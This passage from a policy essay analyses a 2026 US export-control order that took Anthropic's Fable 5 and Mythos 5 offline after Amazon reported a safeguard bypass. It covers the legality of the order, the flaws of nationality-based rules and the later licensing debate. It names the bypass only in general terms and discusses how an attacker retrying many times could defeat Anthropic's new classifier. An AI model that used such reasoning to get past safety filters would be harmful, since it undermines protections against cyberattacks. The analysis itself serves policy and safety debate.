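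This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass itself was harmless, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws in one program might get it to find hard ones in another. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while an official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked all of them. Trying the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find would settle most of the argument, but neither Anthropic nor the official has described such a test.

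### A rule about people that switched off a model

The letter restricted access by both location and nationality. It excluded an American in Paris as well as a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

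The shutdown may have been deliberate. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the wording about foreigners was mainly a way to use export law, since Commerce has no obvious power to order an American company to stop serving Americans.

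Even with perfect passport checks, nationality would have been a poor way to pick out attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of would-be attackers and 70% of honest users are foreign. Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, compared with 1 for switching the model off for everyone and 18 for the hypothetical filter in the earlier example. Attackers could also borrow American identities, which would be much easier for a foreign intelligence service than for a student in Lagos. If half of the foreign attackers did so, the ratio would fall to 0.64, meaning the rule would block a larger share of honest users than of attackers.

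Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, the model it was recalling. Its other models stayed available, so most of those people lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 4.8. But Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, told a court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its survival.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Nationality no longer mattered for anyone whose employer was on the list. This version of the rule was more workable because officials can examine 100 organisations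 one at a time, but not hundreds of millions of users.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. Fable 5, which had Anthropic's strongest filters yet, stayed off for several more days because its users were unknown. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". The objection is fair, but somebody has to choose who gets the most dangerous version of a model, and before June Anthropic had mostly made that choice.

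### The new classifier

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington within two days of the order. They wanted to show they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

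That last claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how the classifier handles new ones.

The tradeoff was that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find every flaw in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's own tests. The classifier therefore does almost nothing to stop people from finding those flaws. It helps only if the same technique would have worked on harder problems, and Anthropic denied that it would have.

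Anthropic reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with a three-week shutdown, though safeguards can be very good in general and still fail on the one case officials are examining.

Anthropic made other commitments besides the classifier to get the models back. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on releases of future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic also promised computing power for government testing. The classifier, the promises, two weeks of meetings and complaints from allies all coincided, so we can't tell which of them persuaded the government. We also can't tell whether the shutdown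 prevented any attacks, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which is too short a period for comparison.

Switching a hosted model back on is technically easy, but some companies may wait longer than others for permission. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, and its chief executive could reach the commerce secretary by phone. A start-up with 20 employees might have waited much longer than three weeks.

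### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the deemed export rule treats this as an export to that person's own country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

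The June order covers a French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to debug a program only if the model is controlled technology and answering the student "releases" it. Both conditions are doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

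The argument about release is weaker still. The student never sees the weights or the source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau concluded in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and that these opinions are still on its website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have it.

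The government's best reply is probably distillation. If a rival can copy much of a model through its answers, giving access does leak the technology, though slowly. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of exchanges. That could justify a limit on volume, but one student's question reveals practically nothing about how the model works.

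Rozenshtein considers two other things the government might claim to control, the model's weights and its individual answers. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a rule on them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. An answer can contain controlled information, and Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it supports blocking only that answer, and Lutnick's letter named whole models without mentioning particular outputs.

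Export law therefore gives the government a decent argument for restricting weights and a possible one for restricting certain responses. The argument is weakest for restricting access, which is what the order did.

Its worldwide scope was another problem. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. The regulation behind it concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown say that using it against every foreigner is unprecedented. Lutnick also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with that power. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily need the interagency process used for licences, but that doesn't really answer the members'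 question about the interim controls power.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible when little of it was public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", and the later analyses mostly support his view. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful, and Commerce could send a similar letter at any time.

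### Voluntary review or licensing?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* approvingly quoted Sacks's statement that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime.

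Sacks overstated what the executive order does. The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, which is different from forbidding it. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Lutnick used one of those. The June letter was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though not with the impression Sacks had given of it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is no longer voluntary in practice. Its main evidence is that OpenAI gave up its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and released the model widely only after the administration approved in July. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that officials could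 secretly favour a friendly company or demand political changes to a model's answers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours free markets, also described a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor.

The administration says companies can choose whether to take part. Kessler weakened that claim in July, when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. If companies join because officials can otherwise block their products, the scheme isn't voluntary in the usual sense. It isn't quite licensing either, since nobody has to apply before a launch. We'd learn more if a major developer released a model without the review, but OpenAI's caution suggests that few will want to.

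Forlini (2026) reported in August that only companies invited to take part would see the finished framework. A developer outside that group therefore can't know which results would lead to a delay.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to replace all this with an agency that reviews models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a claim like Amazon's, and it would have to justify any restriction in writing. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, Fable 5 would have stayed online under this system while engineers fixed the flaw. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Staffing the agency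 would be difficult, because CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has only about 30 people.

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the August framework also exempted open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering including them. The June episode supports nearly the opposite approach, because the framework covers closed models, the kind Anthropic was able to withdraw in under five hours.
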